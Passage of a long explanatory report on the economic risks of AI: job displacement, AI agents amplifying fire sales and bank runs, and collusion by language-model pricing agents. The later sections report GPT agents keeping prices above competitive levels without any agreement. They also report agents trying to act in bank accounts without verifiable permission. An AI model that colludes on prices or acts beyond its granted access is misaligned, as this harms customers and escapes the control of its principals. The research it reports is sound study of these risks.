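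This shows that the phrase is wrong, but it doesn't refute the whole scenario. The accounting rules out a boom in output while every kind of spending falls, but it allows a recession, in which output and income fall together, and in the scenario real GDP does shrink in 2027. The accounts also count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so the totals can balance while firms are failing to sell what they make and are about to cut production. Whether spending falls depends on how people behave.

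Albrecht also disputes Citrini Research's claim that the spiral has "no natural brake", arguing that prices are the brake. ServiceNow's lost revenue is a saving for its customers. When routine office work gets cheaper, so do the things made with it, and buyers have money left to spend elsewhere. Krugman adds that he cannot think of a technology that caused a general crisis by disrupting an industry. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years, and people lost careers and savings, but total demand held up. The technology boom of the 1990s did cause a recession, but only when it ended.

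Citadel Securities argues that the cost of computing would also slow automation. If every company automates at once, the price of computing power should rise until people are cheaper for some tasks. How soon that happens depends on AI's initial cost advantage. In the scenario, an AI agent costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, and does the job of the $180,000 product manager. Its price would have to rise 75-fold before she was competitive again. The $200 figure is invented, and people would become competitive much sooner in jobs where AI's cost advantage is smaller.

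### What comparative advantage guarantees

Citrini Research expects AI to be good at the new jobs too, leaving displaced workers with no jobs to move into. Albrecht replies that, because of comparative advantage, people can have a useful role even if machines are better at everything. In his example, AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding but only 10 times as good at in-person care.

| | Coding done in an hour | Care done in an hour | Coding given up for one unit of care |
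|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose AI moves one hour of work from care to coding. The economy loses 10 units of care and gains 100 of coding. Ten people can replace the lost care by each giving up an hour of coding, which reduces coding output by 10 units. The economy then has as much care as before and 90 more units of coding, so it produces more when care is left to people.

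The argument establishes who should do which job, but not what the job will pay. A person in this example can charge at most a tenth of the hourly price of AI for an hour of care, because above that customers would hire the AI instead. The most the person can earn is $20 an hour if AI costs $200 an hour, and $2 if AI costs $20. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall and regards this as the adjustment that keeps people employed. That answers the claim that people will have no work to do, but someone earning $2 an hour still can't repay a mortgage. Scarce computing power would also help, because it keeps up the price of AI and therefore human wages.

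### Interest rates and government spending

A central bank normally responds to falling demand by cutting interest rates, which encourages borrowing and investment. Citrini Research says that rate cuts could repair the financial side of its crisis but not the underlying cause, since no interest rate makes the product manager worth $180,000 again. Citrini is right about her salary but conflates it with total spending in the economy. Rate cuts can stop a recession without restoring her job if they get other people to spend more, as they do in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

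Rate cuts lose their force near zero, and supporting the economy then falls to governments. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* lists the lack of an aggressive response from Washington among the scenario's questionable assumptions. Citrini Research explains the weak response by supposing that federal revenue is 12% below forecast, because the government mostly taxes pay, and that the parties are fighting over whether to tax AI. But Citrini also notes in its memo that the government accepted deficits of 15% during the Covid pandemic. A country that borrows in its own currency could do so again, especially if prices were falling. Delay seems more plausible than complete inaction, though a delay of a year could still be expensive.

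### Saving, debt and slow adjustment

The objections are weaker where they assume that owners will spend the money they gain at the same rate as the workers who lose it. In the scenario, labour's share of GDP falls from 56% to 46%. Albrecht puts US output at $28 trillion, so workers would lose $2.8 trillion a year if output stayed the same. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 50, consumption would fall by about $1.1 trillion, or 4% of GDP, and other spending would have to rise by the same amount to keep output from falling.

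Albrecht says that the enormous investment in data centres absorbs the owners' savings, but the effect depends on how much that investment grows. Citadel Securities put the investment at $650 billion a year in early 2026. In the scenario, the largest technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter, or $600–800 billion a year, which is at most $150 billion more. Nearly a trillion dollars of spending would still have to come from other investment, exports, government or consumers who borrow because rates have fallen. This is possible, and an economy with cheap AI should offer plenty to invest in, but the spending has to come quickly, or output will fall until savings and investment match.

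Debt makes the problem worse. Krugman argues that AI won't reduce demand, with one exception: the losers might be so heavily indebted that they cut spending by more than the winners increase it. He saw no evidence of this. If the product manager's mortgage costs $4,000 a month, the payments take 27% of her old salary but more than her entire income as a driver. Falling prices, which were supposed to limit the drop in spending, would make her groceries cheaper but leave her mortgage payments the same. If wages fell by 10% across the economy, a debt worth three years' pay would become worth 3.3 years' pay.

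How far the damage spreads depends on the size of the debts and who holds them. Citrini Research puts private credit at $2.5 trillion and the software share of large managers' assets at 7–13%. If that share is typical, and every software loan loses 42 cents on the dollar as Zendesk's does in the scenario, lenders lose between about $75 billion and $135 billion, or half a per cent of GDP at most. A rich economy can absorb that unless it sets off forced sales or a run. Mortgages are large enough to cause a crisis without either, but the mortgage market has not yet failed when the scenario ends.

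Adjustment could also be too slow. In November 2026 the US had 6.9 million unemployed people and an unemployment rate of 4.0%, so a rate of 10.2% would mean roughly 10.7 million more. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the McKinsey Global Institute estimate in *Workforce in motion* that a similar number, about 11 million American workers in declining occupations, may need new kinds of job over the next decade. They expect the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, but only one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. If the same displacement took two years, training courses and licensing boards could not keep up, even if there were eventually enough jobs.

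A milder version of this has happened before. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Some commentators have used it to defend a more moderate form of the scenario. It supports the fear that workers could go decades without sharing in the gains, but counts against the fear of collapsing demand, since output kept growing throughout.

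### What the whole chain needs

Citadel Securities says that a lasting fall in demand would take faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. Those conditions are about right for a permanent slump, but too strict for a severe recession, since nine in ten workers in the scenario still have jobs. Four things would be enough:

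- Companies cut around ten million more jobs than others create, within about two years.
- Owners' extra spending and investment fall well short of what workers stop spending.
- The people who lose income owe a lot, and their lenders respond to losses by selling assets or refusing new loans.
- The central bank and the government do too little, or act too late.

If each of these had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 6%. These odds are only illustrative, but they show why it is reasonable to call this a tail risk and still prepare for it. The chain would end in a deep recession with a financial crisis, which is serious but which societies have survived before. Citrini Research does not suggest anything worse, and writes in its memo that "repricing is not the same as collapse" and that the economy can find a new equilibrium.

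### American jobs in late 2026

In February 2026, Citadel Securities responded to the scenario with current data. Job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and the share of people using AI daily at work was steady. This was good evidence against a collapse already under way but weaker evidence about 2028, because postings measure advertised jobs, not employment, and can reverse quickly.

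Unemployment was still low at the end of the year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, which lowers the unemployment rate without anyone finding work. Discouraged job-seekers probably don't explain the decline, because the number of people who want a job but have stopped looking fell by 547,000 in November. Low immigration is another likely reason unemployment stayed low. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with almost no net immigration, 47,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment from rising.

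None of this refutes the scenario, because it has unemployment staying fairly calm until 2027. White-collar employment is a better early test. A report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). RAISE US has an interest in how people see the problem, because it is a nonprofit that funds retraining and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). But the report itself cautions that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

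A loss of 700,000 jobs is about 2% of white-collar employment, the same fall that Citrini Research expected to cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. No slump followed, and the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that GDP growth was strong in early 2026 and that the white-collar industries were still expanding. The comparison is rough because the decline took more than three years and Citrini Research defines white-collar work more broadly.

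Lost wages would do serious harm to lenders only if established workers lost their pay. According to the report, however, companies are failing to hire people rather than laying them off. A graduate who never gets an office job has no large salary to lose and probably no mortgage, so the damage to her career does little harm to banks.

The clearest harm so far is to young people. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper (2026), finds that employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points among graduates whose degrees most exposed them to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries, much as the product manager does in the scenario. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points, but finds no general "AI jobs apocalypse".

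Among people already in work, AI may be holding down pay more than it is destroying jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's AI, Claude, to do. In the occupations that used AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable loss of jobs. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year or more, about 0.1% of GDP. The lowest earners lost most, and the study found no significant effect on top earners, whereas the scenario depends on high earners losing their incomes. Edlich and Slok's employer, Apollo, has a financial interest in the question because it is one of the private credit managers that suffer in the scenario.

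Employers also report modest effects on employment. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, cite a McKinsey survey in which 14% of respondents said AI had shrunk their workforce, while two-thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32% had expected it to shrink.

Prices and wages are both rising, the opposite of what would produce a debt crisis of this kind. Rainey reports that hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. Workers can buy slightly less, as in the scenario, but their pay in dollars is going up, which makes old debts easier to repay. Inflation is also another possible explanation for the weak hiring, which CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links to high prices and interest rates. Inflation also makes the central bank more reluctant to cut rates if demand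 does weaken.

### When AI earns too little

A fall in AI shares could look like the start of this chain but have the opposite cause. In the scenario, AI works extremely well, and the chipmaker Nvidia reports record revenue while software firms, card companies and lenders collapse. AI shares can also fall because AI earns too little to justify what companies have spent on it, or because a cheaper competitor takes the profits. Bloomberg reports that fears of Chinese competition and of an AI bubble caused several sell-offs in the year before the essay appeared.

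An AI bust could still cause a recession by reducing investment. AI investment is about 2% of GDP, so halving it would directly remove up to 1% of GDP in spending, depending on how much of it the US would have spent on imports. Workers who build data centres and equipment would suffer first, while office workers might keep their jobs for longer because the AI meant to replace them had worked less well than expected. Lower interest rates and ordinary public spending would work well against such a recession, but a tax on automation would help little.

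The two dangers can also combine. Investment in AI partly makes up for the spending lost when workers earn less. If investors lost confidence after companies had already automated many jobs, that investment would shrink while wages were still low, and both would reduce demand.

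## Trading and bank runs when AI agents react alike

Prices can collapse even when jobs and wages stay the same, because investors also react to one another's sales. AI agents, which trade or move money with little human involvement in each step, could make those reactions faster and more alike. The danger comes from two old mechanisms, the fire sale and the bank run.

### How a fall in prices causes more selling

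Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 2%, and some investors sell after a loss. Their sales push prices down further, which triggers more sales. If every 1% fall leads to sales that lower prices by another κ%, the total fall is 2/(1 − κ)%. The multiplier 1/(1 − κ) also magnifies shocks in Cooper and John's model. Prices end up 3.3% lower if κ = 0.4 and 10% lower if κ = 0.8.

κ rises in proportion to the fraction of the market that follows the rule. If κ is 0.4 when a tenth of the market follows it, κ is 0.8 when a fifth does, so doubling the number of followers triples the fall in prices. At a quarter of the market, κ reaches 1, and prices keep falling until the sellers run out of shares or someone with cash decides that shares are cheap enough to buy.

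Differences between investors normally stop most of them from selling at once. If 100 funds each decide independently whether to buy or sell $1 million of shares, most of their orders cancel out, and the gap between purchases and sales is typically about $10 million. If all 100 respond to the same signal in the same way, the gap is $100 million.

Debt can force investors to sell even when they think prices are far too low and would rather hold on. A fund with $100 million of assets and $90 million of debt has $10 million of its own money, and a 5% fall in prices halves that to $5 million. If its lenders let it hold assets worth no more than ten times its own money, it must sell $45 million of assets, nearly half of what it has left.

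Markets had this problem long before AI. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, writes that by October 1987 investors had put $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. On 19 October the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell to almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the American securities and futures regulators published that September. Markets were already nervous that day when an asset manager used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading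 volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them on to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Hardly anyone was willing to keep the contracts they bought. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

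The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and buyers returned. Trading in individual shares was disrupted more severely, because many automated trading systems had shut off so their operators could check whether the prices were real. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% different from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The selling program was probably not the only cause. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

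The program was far simpler than a current AI agent, and a more sophisticated one would probably have slowed down when prices fell. But the recovery depended on other traders who had cash and thought the prices were wrong. If most of them had relied on the same model as the sellers, fewer would have been ready to buy.

### Why depositors run on a sound bank

In a bank run, depositors fear being last in the queue. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard explanation. Banks make long loans but let depositors withdraw at any time, which is useful to people who cannot predict when they will need their money but also makes runs possible.

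A hypothetical bank has 100 depositors who put in $100 each. It lends out all $10,000, and every $100 of loans grows to $150 after two years. Depositors can take out $110 after one year, or wait and share whatever the remaining loans pay. About 20 of them always need their money early, and the bank sells loans to pay them. The table shows how much each depositor who waits receives, depending on the price the bank gets for loans it sells early.

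| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment for waiting, if loans sell at full value | Payment for waiting, if loans sell at 70% of their value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $146 | $129 |
| 40 | $140 | $93 |
| 60 | $128 | $21 |
| 80 | $90 | nothing |

On an ordinary day, 20 people withdraw early, and a depositor gets more by waiting than by taking the $110. If the bank can sell its loans at full value, that remains true until 73 people withdraw. If it gets only 70% of their value, that remains true only until 32 people withdraw, 12 more than on an ordinary day. Fire sales therefore make runs more likely, because a bank that has to sell into a falling market can survive fewer withdrawals.

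The depositors are in a stag hunt, and deposit insurance is the guarantee that keeps them at the better outcome. Diamond and Dybvig also considered a bank that stops paying after the 20th withdrawal. Patient depositors then know their share is safe and have no reason to hurry. But a bank seldom knows how many people really need their money, so a freeze can leave some of them without it.

AI agents could make a bank run develop faster. Someone who hears at dinner a rumour about their bank might do nothing until morning, while an agent that monitors news, interest rates and the bank's share price could move the money in minutes. A depositor who knows that other people have such agents has a reason to get one at least as fast.

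Agents could also make runs less likely. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank. An agent could spread a large balance across several banks so that all of it was insured, leaving the depositor little reason to run.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how fast depositors can already withdraw their money. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the following morning, together more than 80% of the bank's deposits. In 2008, depositors at Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion.

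The automation in this case was online banking, which carried out transfers that people had chosen to make. The customers behaved alike because many were technology start-ups with the same few investors, some of whom told them to withdraw their money, and because insurance covered only about 6% of the bank's deposits. The advice from those investors had much the same effect as a shared AI model might have.

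Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, led the Fed's review of the failure. In November 2026 he warned that AI agents might move deposits automatically when they detect signs of strain at a bank or better interest rates elsewhere, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission.

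Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make an agent-driven run unlikely any time soon. Some banks also restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. But inertia offers less protection than it seems to, since most depositors never move their money because doing so is tedious, and agents are built to take over tedious tasks. Large business accounts add more to the risk of a run than household accounts do, because households' savings mostly fall under the deposit insurance limit.

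### A simulation of AI-managed savings

Kohli's paper uses a detailed simulation to estimate how much AI agents could worsen a market fall. Thousands of clients have agents that read the market, choose investments, check the risk and place the trades. Kohli takes the underlying share returns from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, shuffled in blocks of about 20 days so that calm and turbulent periods stay intact. The agents' trades then move prices by an amount that grows with the square root of the orders the market has yet to absorb.

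The agents run on the same few AI models, so they have similar opinions about which stocks to own. Kohli bases the models' market shares on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the total. The agents also follow similar safety rules. Half of the agents reduce a client's stockholdings when the market becomes more volatile, selling half the stocks in a portfolio that is twice as volatile as its target. Three in ten halve the holdings of a client who has lost more than 15%.

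To describe how similar the opinions are, Kohli calculates how many fully independent investors would produce the same variety:

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the fraction of an agent's opinion that reflects its own client (0.4), ρ is the fraction of the rest that is common to all AI models (0.48), and H measures how concentrated the market for models is (0.66). The answer is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even with an unlimited number of equally popular providers, it would rise only to 3.5. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph, similarly argues that adding more agents cannot reduce the risk from a model they all use.

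But Kohli finds that shared models do not make market-wide selling worse. An agent usually sells one share to buy another, so agents with similar opinions crowd into particular companies without much effect on the market as a whole. The whole market falls when agents cut all their shareholdings at the same time, which the safety rules make them do.

The losses are modest when agents manage 5% of the market. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, their trading lowers the index by at least 1.4%, or by at least 2.2% when they manage 15% of the market. These losses are about 1.5 to 2 times those from an older kind of automated adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client once a month.

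Kohli also replays past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the 20 shares fell by 39.7%, and the agents deepen that fall by another 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they make the fall slightly smaller, because they sell early and start buying again before prices reach the bottom. The danger is therefore greatest in fast crashes.

The next table shows how several remedies affect those rare five-day losses when agents manage 5% of the market. The last column gives the change in clients' risk-adjusted returns.

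| Remedy | Change in rare losses | Clients' return (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | about 0% | about 0 |
| More personal advice | +6% | +0.4 |
| Random variation in agents' opinions | +12% | −2.3 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | +0.4 |
| Varying the safety rules between clients | −52% | about 0 |
| Capping agents' trades on days of heavy selling | −35% | about 0 |
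| The last three together | −63% | +0.4 |

The combination cuts rare losses by 59–70% in tests of 14 alternative assumptions, but the gain for clients disappears in some of those tests. Varying the thresholds matters most when the agents' safety rule responds to volatility, and slower trading matters most when it responds to losses.

If the remedies cost clients nothing, firms might vary their safety rules without regulation. They are less likely to slow their trading voluntarily, because a firm that sells in one day while its rivals take five gets out before most of the fall in prices. Each firm would like the others to be slow, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a regulator would probably have to impose slower trading.

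Kohli's result about shared models holds for everyday opinions, but a mistake in a widely used model can still move the whole market. When a false signal makes the dominant provider's agents pessimistic, the index falls by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same error occurs at one of ten equal providers. Using a variety of models therefore helps protect against errors and sabotage, even if it does little about ordinary selling.

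The simulation also leaves out things that could make the losses larger or smaller. Its clients have no debt, so none of them faces the forced sales that make leveraged funds dangerous. It also has no bargain-hunters to buy when agents sell. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and there is not yet enough data on agents' real trades to check the results.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

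Experiments with language models give some reason for optimism. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, repeated classic tests of herding with language models. In these tests, traders take turns to buy or sell, and each has some private information and can see what earlier traders did. People often ignore their own information and copy the others. The language models mostly relied on their own information and made more rational decisions than people had. They did copy the others in some versions of the test, when they were told to maximise profit and copying was the profitable choice.

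This is evidence against bubbles and panics that spread by imitation. But AI agents can also make the same trade at the same time without watching one another, because they read the same news with the same model. These tests could not show this, because they gave each trader different private information. Other research that Kohli cites found that language models expect recent returns to continue about three times as strongly as human forecasters do. If such agents filled a market, they might imitate one another less than people do and still buy after every price rise.

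### How much agents do so far

Central banks agree that AI agents do little autonomous trading now. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Bank of England found little evidence that financial firms used advanced AI for core trading or lending decisions. Firms thought the systems were too unpredictable and too hard to interpret to be worth the risk. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Barr said in November that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

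Firms are giving agents more freedom in other work. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes an October survey of British financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% let agents act within set limits, and 22% gave them conditional autonomy. Only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work, so they are weak evidence about trading in particular.

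Conventional automation is much further along. Adrian (2026), a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, points out in his speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that computer models already drive much of the trading in shares, currencies and the most heavily traded government bonds. He expects generative AI to speed up the writing and testing of trading strategies, and he worries that fast automated trading will spread to markets with fewer buyers. He also mentions collusion between trading agents, which is a separate problem from panic.

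Breeden and Barr are more concerned about agents reacting alike. Barr's examples are a flaw that several systems share and false information that someone feeds them. The Bank's committee adds that firms deciding whether to use agents may ignore the externality of sharper market moves.

The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. This should give better evidence than Kohli's fixed rules because researchers can change how the agents work and see whether they start to herd. The project's usefulness will depend on whether the models behave the same way when real money is at stake.

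The same central bankers consider cyberattacks a more urgent danger than herding. Breeden called AI's hacking abilities her "most proximate financial stability concern". The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described the risks from agents in trading and payments as less immediate and in some cases more speculative. By November the Bank was pointing to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, singly and in groups, and concluded that they were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat. None of this supports the claim that coordination failure is the main risk from AI, even within finance, though the ranking could change if firms let agents trade.

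### What trading halts can do

American exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. They pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. These "circuit breakers" stopped trading four times in March 2020. Prices kept falling between the halts, and the market reached its lowest point on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve announced a huge expansion of its lending and bond purchases. The halts gave people time to think but could not supply the money investors lacked.

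A badly designed trading halt can increase selling. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if shares fell 5% and closed the market early if they fell 7%. On the fourth trading day, prices hit the first limit soon after the market opened and the second within minutes of the pause ending. Traders had apparently rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The authorities suspended the system that evening.

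Halts probably work best against a mistake, as in the flash crash, when a five-second pause was enough for buyers to return. They may do less against agents that share a model or a safety rule. If the agents have no new information after the pause, they will place the same orders again. Adrian adds that halts may be less effective in private and fragmented markets, where no single exchange can stop the trading.

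Breeden suggests that authorities might need a way to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. This control would have to distinguish selling agents from buying ones. During the flash crash, share prices became absurd after automated traders withdrew, and the danger grows if agents become the market's usual buyers. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, sees agents as a possible threat to the supply of willing buyers and sellers. A cap on daily trades, like the one in Kohli's simulation, may be safer because it slows agents without removing them. In that simulation, the cap applied on 14.6% of days when it was the only remedy, but on 0.7% when agents also traded more slowly and followed more varied rules.

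Halts do little to stop a bank run, because suspending withdrawals seems to confirm the rumour that the bank is in trouble. Guarantees and emergency loans work better, but only if they are arranged in time. Silicon Valley Bank closed on a Friday, and the American authorities announced on Sunday evening that they would protect all its depositors. If AI agents could empty a bank on a Tuesday morning, the authorities would not have a weekend to decide. Banks can arrange in advance which assets they will pledge to the central bank for cash, and British regulators proposed in March 2026 to improve banks' readiness to do this.

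### When a crash does lasting harm

The harm from a crash depends less on how far prices fall than on who loses the money. The American economy kept growing after the crash of 1987, and the flash crash had no visible effect on output or jobs. In 2008 the losses fell on heavily indebted banks and other lenders, which then cut lending to everyone else. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and did not return to 5% until late 2015. Reinhart and Rogoff (2014) studied 100 banking crises in *Recovery from Financial Crises* and found that income per person took about eight years on average to regain its earlier level.

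Agents that manage ordinary savings are therefore less dangerous than agents that manage borrowed money or bank deposits. Kohli's extra 8.6 points in 2020 would have hurt shareholders, but they would have threatened the wider economy mainly by setting off forced sales at indebted funds. The Bank of England already worries about hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in government bonds, and similar AI agents at those funds would add to that weakness.

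Financial crises can also do political damage. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) examined elections in 20 countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, with no similar pattern after ordinary recessions. The worst case is Germany, where the failure of Danatbank in 1931 set off a banking crisis. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler, Peydró and Voth, 2022) found that the Nazi party gained more votes in places with closer ties to the bank.

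A bank failure can therefore contribute to a catastrophe far larger than itself. But Germany had also lost a war and was in a deep depression, and scores of other countries have had banking crises without a comparable catastrophe. The record is strong evidence that runs and fire sales can do serious harm, but only weak evidence that they could do civilisation-level harm.

Most crises end largely because of government rescues, which depend on governments being able to borrow. In November the Bank of England warned that rising public debt around the world was reducing governments' ability to respond to future shocks. A run that a government could have stopped easily in 2007 might be harder to stop now, whether people or AI agents start it.

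## Prices and bargains made by AI agents

Panics are rare, but AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate could also do harm on ordinary days. They might settle on bad prices, miss good bargains or use up something they share. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the ways groups of agents can fail into three types:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to reach it because their actions do not fit together.
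- *Conflict*: agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for any. By this definition, overfishing is a conflict as much as a war is.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where other people need them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination with pairs of AI drivers that must make way for an emergency vehicle. Ordinary copies of the language model GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one copy had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other an Indian rule of pulling over to the left, they failed in 31 of 40. Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, because agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at serving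 its user in ways that harm other people.

Collusion is an odd case for the claim that AI will harm society through coordination failures, because the sellers coordinate well. They escape a prisoner's dilemma among themselves, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

### How sellers keep prices high without an agreement

The main experiments on collusion use a simple market in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If each firm maximizes its profit given the other's price, both charge $1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92. The table shows each firm's profit in one round, calculated from the experiments' demand formula for 100 potential customers.

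| | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| A cuts its price to $1.66 and B stays at $1.92 | $41.0 | $20.2 |
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |

A gains $7.2 in the round when it cuts its price. If B responds by competing for just one round, A earns $22.3 in that round instead of $33.8, a loss of $11.5. The cut therefore doesn't pay if A expects even a brief price war, and both firms can keep charging $1.92 without speaking to each other.

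*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that software can learn to collude by itself. The software used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns in each situation. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for several rounds, then gradually raised them again. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them.

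Language models do not have these drawbacks. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of the two firms a GPT-4 agent and let the agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from earlier rounds. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that its competitor was also a machine. The agents could not exchange messages.

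Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to a monopolist's with the first version, and the average price was $1.69 with the second. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version. The average price was $1.79, or 22% above the competitive price, so the problem remained after two years of progress in AI.

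If both firms charge $1.79, customers lose about $28 a round compared with competitive prices. About $20 of this goes to the firms as extra profit. The other $8 is lost altogether, because some people stop buying.

The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Most sentences that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them. To check whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount.

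The punishments were mild. With the wording about profitability, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other responded by cutting its own by only about 1 cent on average in the next round. In the example above, that is far too little to make undercutting unprofitable. The agents may therefore have kept prices high because they overestimated the risk of a price war, though the average could hide stronger reactions to large cuts.

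If so, high prices might not last once firms look for better agents. When the two firms used different instructions, the one whose agent charged less earned more, which gives firms a reason to switch. But competition would not remove all of the overcharge, since two agents with the wording about sales still charged 15% more than the competitive price.

Changing the instructions is an unreliable remedy. Fish and colleagues told some agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make a quick price cut more attractive. Prices hardly changed, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. In a simulated auction, however, a small change of wording had a large effect. Agents told that lower bids bring higher profits each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. A shopkeeper could not easily predict such effects,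 and asking the AI would not help. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it answered that it would not.

### Evidence from real markets

The experiments have only two sellers and allow no new ones to enter. The best evidence that pricing software raises prices outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt it widely in 2017. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes in its review of the research that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only helped a station predict demand should have raised its margin whatever its competitor did. Hammond and colleagues cite an early version of the petrol study, which estimated the increase at 28% for local pairs. The exact size is uncertain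 because the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software.

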